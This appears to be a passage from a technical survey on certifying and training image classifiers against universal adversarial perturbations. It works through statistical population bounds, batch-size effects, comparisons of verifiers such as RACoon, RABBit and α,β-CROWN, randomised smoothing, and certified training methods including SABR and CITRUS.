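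The proof needs the batch to be representative only at a single perturbation, δ*, which was fixed before anyone drew the batch. The integer program searches through infinitely many perturbations, and the δ it returns depends on the images in the batch, but this search can only lower C, which is the safe direction. The proof therefore does not have to control the sampling error at every perturbation, which is why t* does not depend on the number of pixels.

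Similar arguments are common in stochastic optimisation, where one replaces an expected value with a sample average and optimises that. Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, observe that the optimal value of the sampled problem estimates the true one with an accuracy almost independent of the problem's dimension, even though the optimal solution may be much less accurate. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) credits Luedtke and Ahmed with a one-sided bound for problems whose constraints may be violated with a small probability. The probability that this bound fails also shrinks exponentially with the sample size.

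The argument does not work in reverse, so C + t* is not an upper bound on the population UAP accuracy. Much of the effect of the perturbation that does the most damage to a batch may come from peculiarities of those images. Showing that a network is vulnerable requires testing the perturbation on fresh images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did.

Zeng and colleagues' own proof replaces S with the share of inputs whose linear bounds are all positive at δ*. This requires the verifier to bound each input separately, because otherwise the inputs' contributions would not be independent. RACoon tunes the bounds of several inputs together, so that proof does not cover it. Banerjee and Singh still apply Theorem 2 to RACoon. The version above justifies this because it only requires C to be a sound lower bound for the batch. For the same reason, it also covers RABBit and integer programs that stop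 early with a proven lower bound.

### How much to subtract

The table gives t* for 90% confidence, next to the value from Hoeffding's inequality, √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)).

| Inputs in the batch | t* (Bennett) | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

With ten inputs, a certificate of 41% or less gives no information about the population. For large n, halving the amount subtracted takes about four times as many inputs.

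Hoeffding's inequality always subtracts less here, so Theorem 2 is slightly weaker than it needs to be. *Monte-Carlo optimizations for resource allocation problems in stochastic network systems* (2012) uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the value of one fixed decision from samples, and names Bennett's as a way to get tighter bounds. Bennett's inequality is tighter when the variance is known to be small, but Zeng and colleagues set the variance to 1/4, which removes that advantage.

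An exact calculation gives an even stronger guarantee. The number of correct answers at δ* follows a binomial distribution, so a user can find the lowest population accuracy at which a count at least as high as the certified one would have a 10% chance. If a verifier certifies 18 of 20 inputs, Theorem 2 guarantees 62% accuracy and the binomial calculation guarantees about 75%. If it certifies all 20, the guarantees are 72% and 89%.

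Zeng and colleagues demonstrate the theorem on a normally trained four-layer MNIST network at ε = 6/255. From 1,000 images, they conclude with at least 90% confidence that accuracy under any permitted universal perturbation is above 84.73%. Adding t* back implies a batch certificate of about 88.2%, from which the binomial calculation would guarantee an accuracy of nearly 87%.

With small batches, the amount subtracted can be larger than the differences between verifiers. On a normally trained MNIST network at ε = 0.08, RACoon certifies an average of 54.0% for batches of 20, but Banerjee and Singh estimate 26.5% for the population.

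### Why larger batches give higher certificates

Sampling error is not the only reason why C differs from the population UAP accuracy. Let V(δ) be the probability that a random input's linear bounds are all positive at δ, and V̂(δ) the share of the batch for which they are. Then C is the minimum of V̂, and

U(δ*) − C = [U(δ*) − V(δ*)] + [V(δ*) − V̂(δ*)] + [V̂(δ*) − C].

The difference U(δ*) − V(δ*) measures how loose the linear bounds are. Zeng and colleagues keep this term in a stronger form of their theorem, which nobody can evaluate in practice because U and δ* are unknown. The difference V(δ*) − V̂(δ*) is sampling error and can have either sign. The last bracket, V̂(δ*) − C, is never negative and measures the extra damage a perturbation can do when it is chosen for this particular batch.

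The integer program adds no error to the batch's certificate. But because it finds the exact minimum for the batch, C is too low for the population, especially when the batch is small.

Inputs A and B from the earlier examples show how large it can be. At radius 1, A fails when δ ≤ −0.2 and B when δ ≥ 0.1. Suppose half of the population behaves like A and half like B. A single perturbation can defeat either half but not both, so the population UAP accuracy is 50%. In a random batch, the worst perturbation defeats whichever type is more common, so the batch's UAP accuracy is the share of the rarer type.

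| Inputs in the batch | Average UAP accuracy of a batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 37.7% |
| 20 | 41.2% |
| 100 | 46.0% |
| Whole population | 50% |

The verifier is exact here, since slope 1 for A's ReLU gives the true count. Every row uses the same network and radius. Certificates for batches of 5, 10, 20 and 100 are therefore not comparable, and one verifier can appear better than another just because it was run on larger batches.

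The minimum accuracy over δ, averaged over random batches, never falls as batches grow. Leaving out each of k + 1 inputs in turn gives k + 1 smaller batches of k inputs. At any δ, the accuracy on the full batch is the average of the accuracies on the smaller ones. At the full batch's worst δ, each smaller batch's accuracy is at least its own minimum, so the full batch's minimum is at least the average of the smaller batches' minimums. Averaging over random draws gives the result.

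For k = 1, the expected value is the per-input robust accuracy, because each input faces its own worst perturbation. The expected value can never exceed the population UAP accuracy, since the minimum for a batch is at most S and the expected value of S is U(δ*). *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) attributes the corresponding general result for maximisation problems to Mak and colleagues (1999). In *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (2018), the same bias makes a confidence bound conservative but still correct.

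The number of pixels can affect how fast the certificates approach the population value, even though it does not affect t*. With two classes, each input has one linear bound. If the coefficient vectors of k bounds are linearly independent, some δ of unrestricted size makes all k bounds negative at once. With 784 pixels, this can happen for hundreds of images. The radius restricts such perturbations, but a batch of 20 may still be small enough for one δ to attack most of its images individually.

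Banerjee and Singh's results for batches of 20, 30 and 50 images agree with this. They ran a per-input verifier and Zeng and colleagues' method on the same images. The expected per-input share does not depend on batch size, so the joint method's lead should grow as batches get larger. The lead grew at each step on all five MNIST networks. On the normally trained network, it rose from 9.5 to 12.7 and then 14.2 percentage points.

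On that network, RACoon's lead over Zeng and colleagues' method instead shrank from 6 points at 20 images to 1 point at 50, probably because RACoon jointly tunes bounds for only six selected inputs, which make up a smaller share of a larger batch.

Batch size may also explain a difference within Zeng and colleagues' own results. For the same kind of network at the same radius, the certificate was about 88.2% on 1,000 images but averaged 78.67% on batches of 100. Some of this difference could come from the choice of images, but a larger batch is expected to give a higher certificate.

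The same effect limits what a population bound guarantees for small groups of future inputs, because the bound applies to an attacker who commits to one perturbation for the whole distribution. In the example, such an attacker leaves 50% of inputs correct on average, but one who sees the next five inputs before choosing a δ for them leaves only 31.3%.

### Averaging over several batches

Large batches give higher certificates but may take too long to solve. The average certificate of several smaller batches, weighted by batch size, is also a sound lower bound for all their inputs together. This is because, under the worst δ for the full set, at least the certified number of inputs in each batch are still classified correctly.

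Xu and Singh evaluate networks in this way, averaging over batches of five images across a whole test set. The example with A and B shows how large the disadvantage of using batches of five can be.

An average of this kind also gives a bound for unseen inputs. According to *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches* (2014), averaging the minima of independent batches is a standard way to estimate a lower bound in stochastic optimisation. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Banerjee and Singh state this bound for universal perturbations, but it follows from the proof of Theorem 2.

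Take M independent batches of k inputs, and let C̄ be the average of their certificates. Each certificate is at most the share of its batch that the network classifies correctly under δ*. So C̄ is at most the share of correct answers under δ* among all Mk inputs. This share is an average of Mk independent zeros and ones with expected value U(δ*), and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

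U(δ) ≥ C̄ − √(ln(1/ξ)/(2Mk)) for every permitted δ.

McDiarmid's inequality gives the same subtraction. It applies to any function of independent inputs that changes little when one input changes. Replacing one input changes the true UAP accuracy of its batch by at most 1/k, and the average over the batches by at most 1/(Mk).

Banerjee and Singh average their certificates over ten random batches of 20 but subtract 0.28, the amount for a single batch. For ten batches and 90% confidence, the subtraction is about 0.076. If the ten batches were independent draws, their 54.0% for RACoon supports a population bound of about 46.4% instead of 26.5%.

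The subtraction depends only on the total number of inputs, so ten batches of 20 and one batch of 200 have the same sampling error. However, the smaller batches give a lower certificate. Using more batches of 20 does not make up for this loss, because their average converges to the expected certificate for that batch size.

### What the sample has to be

Both bounds assume the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the network will receive inputs from in use. The network must also be fixed before the draw. If developers trained it on the batch, or chose it because it did well there, then δ* depends on the batch and the proof fails. Training images are therefore unsuitable, and so are test images that developers have used repeatedly to choose between networks.

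When inputs are related, the effective sample is smaller than the number of inputs. A thousand frames from ten videos may contain little more information than ten independent images, for which t* is 0.41, compared with 0.035 for a thousand independent images.

If the extent of a change in the distribution is known, the weaker bound is easy to calculate. Suppose 10% of future inputs come from a new camera and the rest follow the old distribution. In the worst case, the network misclassifies every input from the new camera, and the 84.73% in the MNIST example falls to 0.9 × 84.73%, or about 76.3%. If the extent of the change is unknown, the batch gives no guarantee.

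The confidence level applies to one claim. A user who certifies ten networks or ten radii and wants 90% confidence that all ten bounds hold can set ξ = 0.01 for each. With 100 images, this raises t* from 0.115 to 0.166. If the user instead certifies ten independent batches at ξ = 0.1 and reports only the best, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false can be as high as 65%.

Finally, U(δ) is an average over all inputs and gives no guarantee for a particular class. The bound of 84.73% allows a universal perturbation to cause errors on up to 15.27% of images. Since each digit makes up roughly a tenth of MNIST, a perturbation could make the network misread every 7 without violating the bound. To rule this out, a user would have to certify a separate random sample of 7s.

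## Certified accuracies compared with per-input certificates and with attacks

Three sets of experiments measure how much more a verifier can certify when all inputs must share one perturbation. Zeng and colleagues used batches of 100 images, Banerjee and Singh batches of 10 or 20, and Suresh and colleagues batches of 50. Larger batches tend to give higher certified accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment. The gain also depends heavily on the per-input verifier used for comparison. It can exceed 20 percentage points over a fast, approximate verifier but is at most 4.8 points over the best complete ones.

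### The same linear bounds with and without sharing

Zeng and colleagues' comparison best isolates the effect of sharing one perturbation across inputs, because both methods start from linear bounds computed by the same library. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds, with the per-input figure before each arrow and the shared figure after it. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

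| Network and training | Smallest radius | Next radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Conv-small, standard | 4/255: 94.00 → 95.00 | 6/255: 80.67 → 86.33 | 8/255: 52.33 → 63.33 |
| MNIST Conv-4-layer, standard | 4/255: 93.33 → 95.33 | 6/255: 69.00 → 78.67 | 8/255: 40.67 → 52.00 |
| MNIST Conv-big, standard | 4/255: 41.67 → 45.33 | 6/255: 6.67 → 8.67 | 8/255: 0 → 0 |
| MNIST Conv-small, adversarial | 16/255: 94.67 → 95.33 | 32/255: 34.67 → 44.33 | – |
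| MNIST Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 16/255: 96.67 → 97.00 | 32/255: 54.33 → 67.00 | – |
| MNIST Conv-big, adversarial | 16/255: 69.67 → 70.67 | 32/255: 0 → 0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-2B, adversarial | 1/255: 43.33 → 46.33 | 3/255: 28.67 → 33.00 | – |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-4B, adversarial | 1/255: 51.00 → 54.67 | 3/255: 0 → 0 | – |

The largest gain is 12.67 points, for the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255. All six gains of more than 5 points occur where the per-input method certifies between 34% and 81% of the images. Where it certifies more than 90% or less than 10%, the gain is at most 2 points.

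When the per-input method already certifies nearly every image, sharing one δ across images can add little. For example, if the per-input method fails on six images, sharing can certify at most five of them, because each has some δ at which one of its bounds is not positive, and an attacker can always choose that δ. Dividing the gain by the share of images the per-input method leaves uncertified adjusts for this limit. For the normally trained Conv-4-layer, sharing certifies 30% of the remaining images at 4/255, 31% at 6/255 and 19% at 8/255, so by this measure it helps about as much at the smallest radius as at the middle one.

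At large radii the linear bounds can be so loose that an image has a negative bound even at δ = 0, where the network usually classifies the image correctly. The accuracy given by the shared certificate is at most the fraction of images whose bounds are all positive at δ = 0, and the same limit applies at any other single perturbation.

The zeros for Conv-big mean that a single δ leaves every image in the batch with at least one non-positive bound. A user can check whether loose bounds are the cause by counting the images whose constants bᵢⱼ are all positive, since these constants are the values of the bounds at δ = 0. If there are few such images but the network classifies the unperturbed batch correctly, the low certificate comes from the bounds.

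A moderate per-input result does not guarantee a large gain. ResNet-4B has a per-input certified accuracy of 51.00% at 1/255 but gains only 3.67 points. CIFAR-10 networks of this size misclassify many images even without a perturbation, so the per-input figure may be closer to the highest possible one.

The results also vary between runs. For the adversarially trained Conv-small at 32/255, the shared method gains 9.66 points over the per-input method, but the standard deviations are 9.39 points for the shared method and 5.31 for the per-input one. If both methods used the same images, the shared method cannot score lower, because sharing the perturbation across inputs cannot lower a certificate built from the same bounds. The size of the gain is much less certain with three runs.

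### How much comes from tighter bounds

RACoon makes inputs share δ and also tunes the ReLU slopes, so comparing it with an untuned per-input verifier mixes two improvements. Banerjee and Singh ran the components separately, which lets us estimate their contributions. The table gives average certified accuracies over ten random batches of 20 images for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. "Fixed" means that the verifier does not tune the slopes, and "shared, fixed" is the method of Zeng and colleagues. Like DiffAI, IBP (interval bound propagation) and COLT are training methods intended to make networks easier to certify.

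| Network and training | ε | Per-input, fixed | Shared, fixed | Per-input, tuned | RACoon | RACoon time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, standard | 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 5.2 s |
| MNIST small, adversarial | 0.10 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 4.3 s |
| MNIST small, IBP | 0.13 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 2.0 s |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | 0.13 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 4.0 s |
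| MNIST small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 2.7 s |
| MNIST medium, IBP | 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 2.3 s |
| MNIST large, DiffAI | 0.20 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 93.0 | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, standard | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 7.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 29.0 | 5.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 6.8 s |
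| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, COLT | 8/255 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 11.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 medium, IBP | 3/255 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 11.9 s |

On the small MNIST network trained with IBP, RACoon certifies 14.5 points more than the untuned per-input verifier, but tuning the slopes for individual images, without any sharing, accounts for 9.5 of those points. On the MNIST network with standard training, tuning accounts for only 4 of the 15.5 points, and on the corresponding CIFAR-10 network it accounts for none of the 6-point gain.

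Over all 14 networks, RACoon leads the untuned per-input verifier by an average of 13 points. Per-input tuning alone adds 6.5 of them, and making the inputs share δ, including the joint tuning, adds the other 6.5. This split depends on the order in which one adds the two improvements, because they reinforce each other. If sharing comes first, with the slopes fixed, it adds only 2.9 points on average, and tuning adds the remaining 10.1.

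Tight bounds computed for each input separately often certify more than looser bounds that account for all inputs sharing one perturbation. The tuned per-input verifier certified more than Zeng and colleagues' method on ten of the 14 networks, the same on one, and less on three. Those three networks had standard or adversarial training, which does not aim to make the bounds tight.

The samples are small. Ten CIFAR-10 batches contain only 100 images, so a gain of three points means three more images. For the large MNIST network, Banerjee and Singh report 81.5%, 81.5% and 91.5% in their main results but 80.0%, 80.0% and 93.0% in the component test, probably because they drew different images.

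RACoon took 2 to 12 seconds per batch on these networks, while Zeng and colleagues' method took 0.9 to 3.5 seconds. RACoon's times are still low. Banerjee and Singh note that the international competition for neural network verifiers allowed 200 seconds per input for similar networks.

### Comparison with complete per-input verifiers

Suresh and colleagues used a much stronger baseline. They compared RABBit with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN, three complete per-input verifiers that use branch and bound. MN-BaB also bounds several ReLUs together, and GCP-CROWN adds linear constraints known as cutting planes. Every verifier had up to 50 minutes per batch, and the table gives averages over ten batches. CROWN is a fast per-input verifier with fixed slopes, and "best per-input" is the highest of the per-input results. SABR, like CITRUS, is a training method aimed at certification.

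| Network and training | ε | CROWN | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Best per-input | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 small, standard | 1/255 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 small, SABR | 2/255 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 small, CITRUS | 2/255 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 46.6 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
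| MNIST small, standard | 0.07 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | 0.13 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| MNIST small, SABR | 0.15 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| MNIST small, CITRUS | 0.15 | 28.8 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

On every network, α,β-CROWN certified a higher accuracy than RACoon, even though it does not use the fact that the images share a perturbation. The difference was 28.4 points on the MNIST network trained with CITRUS. RACoon needs only seconds, so it can still be the better choice when time is short, but a user with an hour would get a higher certified accuracy from a per-input verifier with branch and bound.

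For the small MNIST network trained with DiffAI, RACoon's apparent gain depends on which per-input verifier is the baseline. Banerjee and Singh tested this kind of network at ε = 0.13, where RACoon certified 68.0%, 12 points more than the per-input verifier they used. At the same radius, α,β-CROWN, also a per-input verifier, certifies 76.6% on Suresh and colleagues' batches. The images and batch sizes differ, but batch size does not affect the expected result of a per-input verifier.

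RABBit leads CROWN by an average of 23.6 points. The best per-input verifier, which does not use the fact that the perturbation is shared, leads CROWN by 20.7 points, almost nine-tenths as much. RABBit's lead over that verifier averages 2.9 points. The paper lists a gain of 1.6 points for the large CIFAR-10 network, but the accuracies it reports differ by 1.4. With 500 images per network, the largest lead over the per-input verifier, 4.8 points, amounts to only 24 images.

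Even among complete verifiers, the size of RABBit's lead depends on the baseline. On the MNIST network trained with SABR, RABBit is 13.0 points ahead of α,β-CROWN, the verifier it builds on, but only 3.2 ahead of GCP-CROWN. RABBit might certify more if it also used cutting planes, but it would not necessarily keep its lead.

These leads also do not isolate the effect of sharing one perturbation across images. Some of RABBit's extra certificates may be for images that are robust even to perturbations chosen for them individually, but that the other verifiers could not certify within 50 minutes.

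A per-input attack would help distinguish the two cases. If it finds a separate adversarial perturbation for 35% of the images, no sound per-input verifier can certify more than 65%, and any UAP certificate above 65% must rely on the perturbation being shared across images. The result tables in the three papers include no such attack.

The missing baseline also affects the comparison with RaVeN, the verifier that tracks differences between runs. For the MNIST network trained with DiffAI, on batches of five images, RaVeN certified 66.0%, RACoon 63.0% and RABBit 82.0%. Suresh and colleagues left per-input verifiers out of that table. But α,β-CROWN, a per-input verifier, certified 76.6% on larger batches for the same network and radius, so RABBit's lead over RaVeN probably comes mostly from branching on individual images.

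Suresh and colleagues calculate all their percentages over only the images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. This makes little difference for MNIST, where the networks are at least 96.8% accurate, but a large one for CIFAR-10. The small DiffAI network classifies only 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so RABBit's 59.8% corresponds to about 27% of all images, and its 4.8-point lead corresponds to about 2.2 points.

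Banerjee and Singh say only that they selected their inputs at random, but they probably excluded misclassified images too. Their per-input verifier certifies 52.0% of images on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network at 1/255. CROWN certifies 44.8% of the correctly classified images on a network of the same design at that radius, which would be about 28% of all images. The 52.0% is much closer to CROWN's figure for correctly classified images than to its figure for all images.

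### The interval between certificate and attack

Zeng and colleagues also ran three recent attacks on their three adversarially trained MNIST networks. Every certified accuracy was below every accuracy under attack. A sound certified accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under attack, so this is a useful check for programming errors, but it does not show that the certified accuracies are close to the true worst-case accuracies.

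In their tests on ResNet-4B, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack varies widely. The dataset is listed as CIFAR-10 but is probably an easier one. For a network trained with IBP, certified accuracy is 95.66% and accuracy under attack is 98.59% at 16/255, so the true value is known to within three points. At 80/255, the same training method gives 40.67% and 94.83%. A normally trained network at that radius has a certified accuracy of 0% and an accuracy of 26.46% under the strongest attack, so it is certainly vulnerable.

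The two ends of the interval apparently come from different sets of images. An average over three runs of 100 images must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, and the attacked accuracies are not, so Zeng and colleagues must have measured them on a larger set. If the 100 images are a random sample from that larger set, the interval is still valid for it, apart from sampling error.

Either end of the interval can be far from the true accuracy. At 80/255, a network trained with FGSM, a one-step form of adversarial training, kept about 98% accuracy under two of the attacks but only 79.22% under a third. Without the third attack, the upper end would have been almost 19 points higher.

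Better verifiers reveal similar errors in the lower bound. On the MNIST network trained with CITRUS, CROWN certifies 28.8% and RABBit 74.6% of the same kind of images at the same radius. The network's true UAP accuracy must therefore be at least about 46 points above CROWN's figure. Suresh and colleagues report no universal attack on this network and exclude misclassified images, so the upper bound is still 100%.

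Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so it also can't show by itself which of two networks has the higher UAP accuracy. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to compare architectures and defences, and by that measure Conv-big is the worst of their MNIST networks. But they acknowledge that looser bounds may explain the poor results of larger networks. A network is proven to have a higher UAP accuracy than another only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. The IBP-trained ResNet-4B meets this condition against the normally trained one at 80/255, where its certified accuracy is 40.67% and the other's accuracy under attack is 26.46%, but not at 16/255.

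### Network size and ImageNet

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Banerjee and Singh's networks range from 60,000 parameters in four layers to 2.5 million in seven. RABBit's results cover the 80,000-parameter networks and one with 2.5 million. Zeng and colleagues' largest MNIST network has about 2 million parameters, judging by the layer sizes they list.

None of the three papers has results for ImageNet. Banerjee and Singh, and later Suresh and colleagues, state that deterministic verifiers do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, whether the verifiers handle one input or several.

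With 1,000 classes, a batch of 100 images has 99,900 margins, and the linear bound on each margin has 150,528 coefficients if the images are 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Storing these bounds at four bytes per number would take about 60 gigabytes, more than the 40 gigabytes on the graphics card that both groups used. The integer program would need almost 100,000 binary variables, compared with 900 for a ten-class problem. A verifier could save memory by discarding rival classes whose bounds are always positive, but it would still have to compute useful bounds through a much deeper network.

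Randomised smoothing avoids this computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing*, replace the network with a smoothed classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability at least p under the noise, where p > ½. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

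R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The verifier estimates p by sampling, so it only has to run the network and never has to analyse the ReLUs. Cohen and colleagues were able to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

A per-input guarantee also covers universal perturbations, so this is a valid UAP certificate at ImageNet scale, but its radius is tiny. A perturbation that changes each of 150,528 values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√150,528, or about 388ε. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers every perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε only up to ε = 0.0013, about a third of 1/255. Universal attacks commonly use ε = 10/255, roughly thirty times as much.

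Adding more noise does not easily close this gap. Covering every δ with ε = 10/255 requires R to be about 15.2. Even if the network gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, we can only conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. To reach 15.2, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would hide the image. Later methods try to prove larger radii for the same smoothed classifier. Li and colleagues (2022), for example, also sample from a second noise distribution.

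Knowing that all inputs share a perturbation does not help if the verifier has only each input's certified radius. The radius rules out harm from shorter perturbations in every direction, but does not show which longer ones are harmful. The longest permitted δ exceeds the radius of every input that fails the per-input test, so the verifier cannot rule out that a single δ flips them all. The shared certificate is therefore the same as the per-input one. Zeng and colleagues' method can do better because its linear bounds depend on the direction of δ.

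Banerjee and Singh cite smoothing-based methods for properties of several runs, but note that their guarantees are probabilistic, apply only to the smoothed model, and require a lot of computation at inference. Even after certification, the smoothed classifier must run the network many times for every prediction. A certificate from RACoon or RABBit applies to the original network, which needs only one run per input.

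## Training networks for certified universal robustness

The verifiers described so far analyze networks that are already trained, but how a network was trained often matters more than the verifier. In Banerjee and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, RACoon certified two-thirds as many images on a small network trained with interval bounds as on one with standard training, even though the radius was six times as large for the interval-trained network. Training can raise the certificate both by making the network more robust and by making its margins easier to bound.

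### The training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss L, which is small when the network scores the correct class far above its rivals. To protect against perturbations chosen separately for each input, developers minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f(x) is the list of class scores and E is the average over the data. For universal perturbations, Xu and Singh put the maximum outside the average and minimise

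max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Mummadi and colleagues proved that the expected loss under a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) never exceeds the expected per-input adversarial loss, so per-input training also protects against UAPs. However, it penalises failures that no single perturbation could cause together, which tends to reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

Computing the worst-case loss exactly, whether per-input or universal, is infeasible for a network of useful size. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at a perturbation found by an attack, which is a lower bound. Certified training replaces it with an upper bound from a verifier, or with an estimate based on one. The universal loss is harder to train on because it shares one perturbation across the whole training set, so it can't be split into a separate problem for each image as the per-input loss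 can, and training software handles only a small batch at a time.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a much cruder way to bound a network than the method of lines. It keeps only an interval for each unit. A linear layer treats the centres of the intervals like an ordinary input and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of its weights. A ReLU acts on both ends of its interval. If m̲ⱼ is the resulting lower bound on the margin against rival class j, the training loss is

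ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m̲ⱼ)).

For the earlier margin 0.6 − ReLU(δ) + ReLU(2δ − 1) with |δ| ≤ 1, both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the interval bound is 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, while the true minimum is 0.1. Training on this bound gives a loss of 0.91 instead of the true worst-case loss of 0.64, which penalizes the network for a misclassification that no allowed δ causes.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) report in *Certified Training* that, counterintuitively, the least precise bounds lead to the highest certified accuracies. They cite earlier work that attributes this to more precise bounds making optimisation harder. IBP networks are easy to certify but have poor standard accuracy.

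Their own method, SABR, keeps interval bounds but applies them to a smaller region. It first runs projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back inside the permitted range. It then computes interval bounds for only a small box of radius τ around the perturbed image, shifted if necessary to fit within the radius ε. This is ordinary IBP training when τ = ε, and it becomes adversarial training as τ approaches 0.

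In the example, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.5. For a box of radius 0.1 around it, the interval bound is 0 and the true minimum is still 0.1, so the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The benefit is larger in deep networks. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. They also proved that if a ReLU's inputs are more often negative than positive, its average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width, so halving the input width more than halves the average output width.

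*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which divides the network instead of the input region. TAPS computes interval bounds through the first part of the network, then runs an attack inside the resulting box to estimate the worst output of the second part. The errors partly cancel because the intervals overestimate the loss and the attack underestimates it.

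SABR and TAPS can both underestimate the worst-case loss, and Mao and colleagues call such training methods unsound. This does not affect the soundness of the later certificates, because a separate verifier produces them. But Mao and colleagues warn that networks trained this way can be harder to certify.

### Common perturbations and a chain of bounds

CITRUS, Xu and Singh's method, adapts SABR to universal perturbations. They introduce it as the first certified training method for this purpose. Its theory starts from k-common perturbations, which make the network misclassify at least k inputs in a dataset. Let C(k) be the set of permitted perturbations that do so, and define

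E(k) = average over the inputs x of [ max over δ in C(k) of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Let u* be the perturbation that maximises the average loss, and let κ* be the number of inputs it makes the network misclassify. Xu and Singh's Theorem 1 states that

max over δ of E[L(f(x + δ), y)] ≤ E(κ*) ≤ E(κ* − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1).

The first inequality holds because u* belongs to C(κ*), so each input's loss at u* is at most that input's maximum loss over C(κ*). The others hold because a perturbation that causes k errors also causes at least k − 1, so the sets grow as k falls, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be lower.

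E(κ*) is the tightest bound in the chain, but finding κ* would require finding u* or intersecting the failure regions of all the inputs. Xu and Singh choose k = 2 because it leads to an efficient algorithm and penalises only perturbations that affect more than one input. The resulting bound is valid only if κ* is at least 2, but they argue that if κ* is 1, training has probably already succeeded.

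Over a whole training set, k = 2 would have almost no effect. A CIFAR-10 network typically misclassifies thousands of images even without a perturbation. If the network makes at least two errors under every permitted δ, C(2) contains every permitted δ, and E(2) equals the per-input loss. The restriction has an effect only because CITRUS applies it to small batches, where many perturbations cause one error or none.

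The argument that κ* = 1 means success is also only partly right within a batch. No single perturbation misclassifies both input A, with margin ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3, and input B, with margin 0.1 − δ, so C(2) is empty and there is nothing to penalise. Yet the UAP accuracy of the pair is 50%. For a batch of five, C(2) can be empty when the UAP accuracy is 80%.

Finding C(2) still takes too much computation, so Theorem 2 replaces it with a larger set that is easier to approximate. For an input x₀ in the batch, the maximum loss over C(2) is at most the maximum loss over all perturbations that make the network misclassify at least one of the other inputs. This holds because a perturbation that causes two errors in the batch must cause at least one on an input other than x₀. The larger set therefore leaves out perturbations that cause an error only on x₀.

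### The CITRUS algorithm

For each batch, CITRUS does the following:

1. For every input xⱼ, run a PGD attack to find a perturbation vⱼ that raises the loss on xⱼ, with no coordinate larger than ε − τ.
2. Add vⱼ to every other input xᵢ in the batch.
3. Compute the IBP loss for xᵢ over the box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ, using the correct class of xᵢ.
4. Add up the losses over all pairs with i ≠ j and update the weights.

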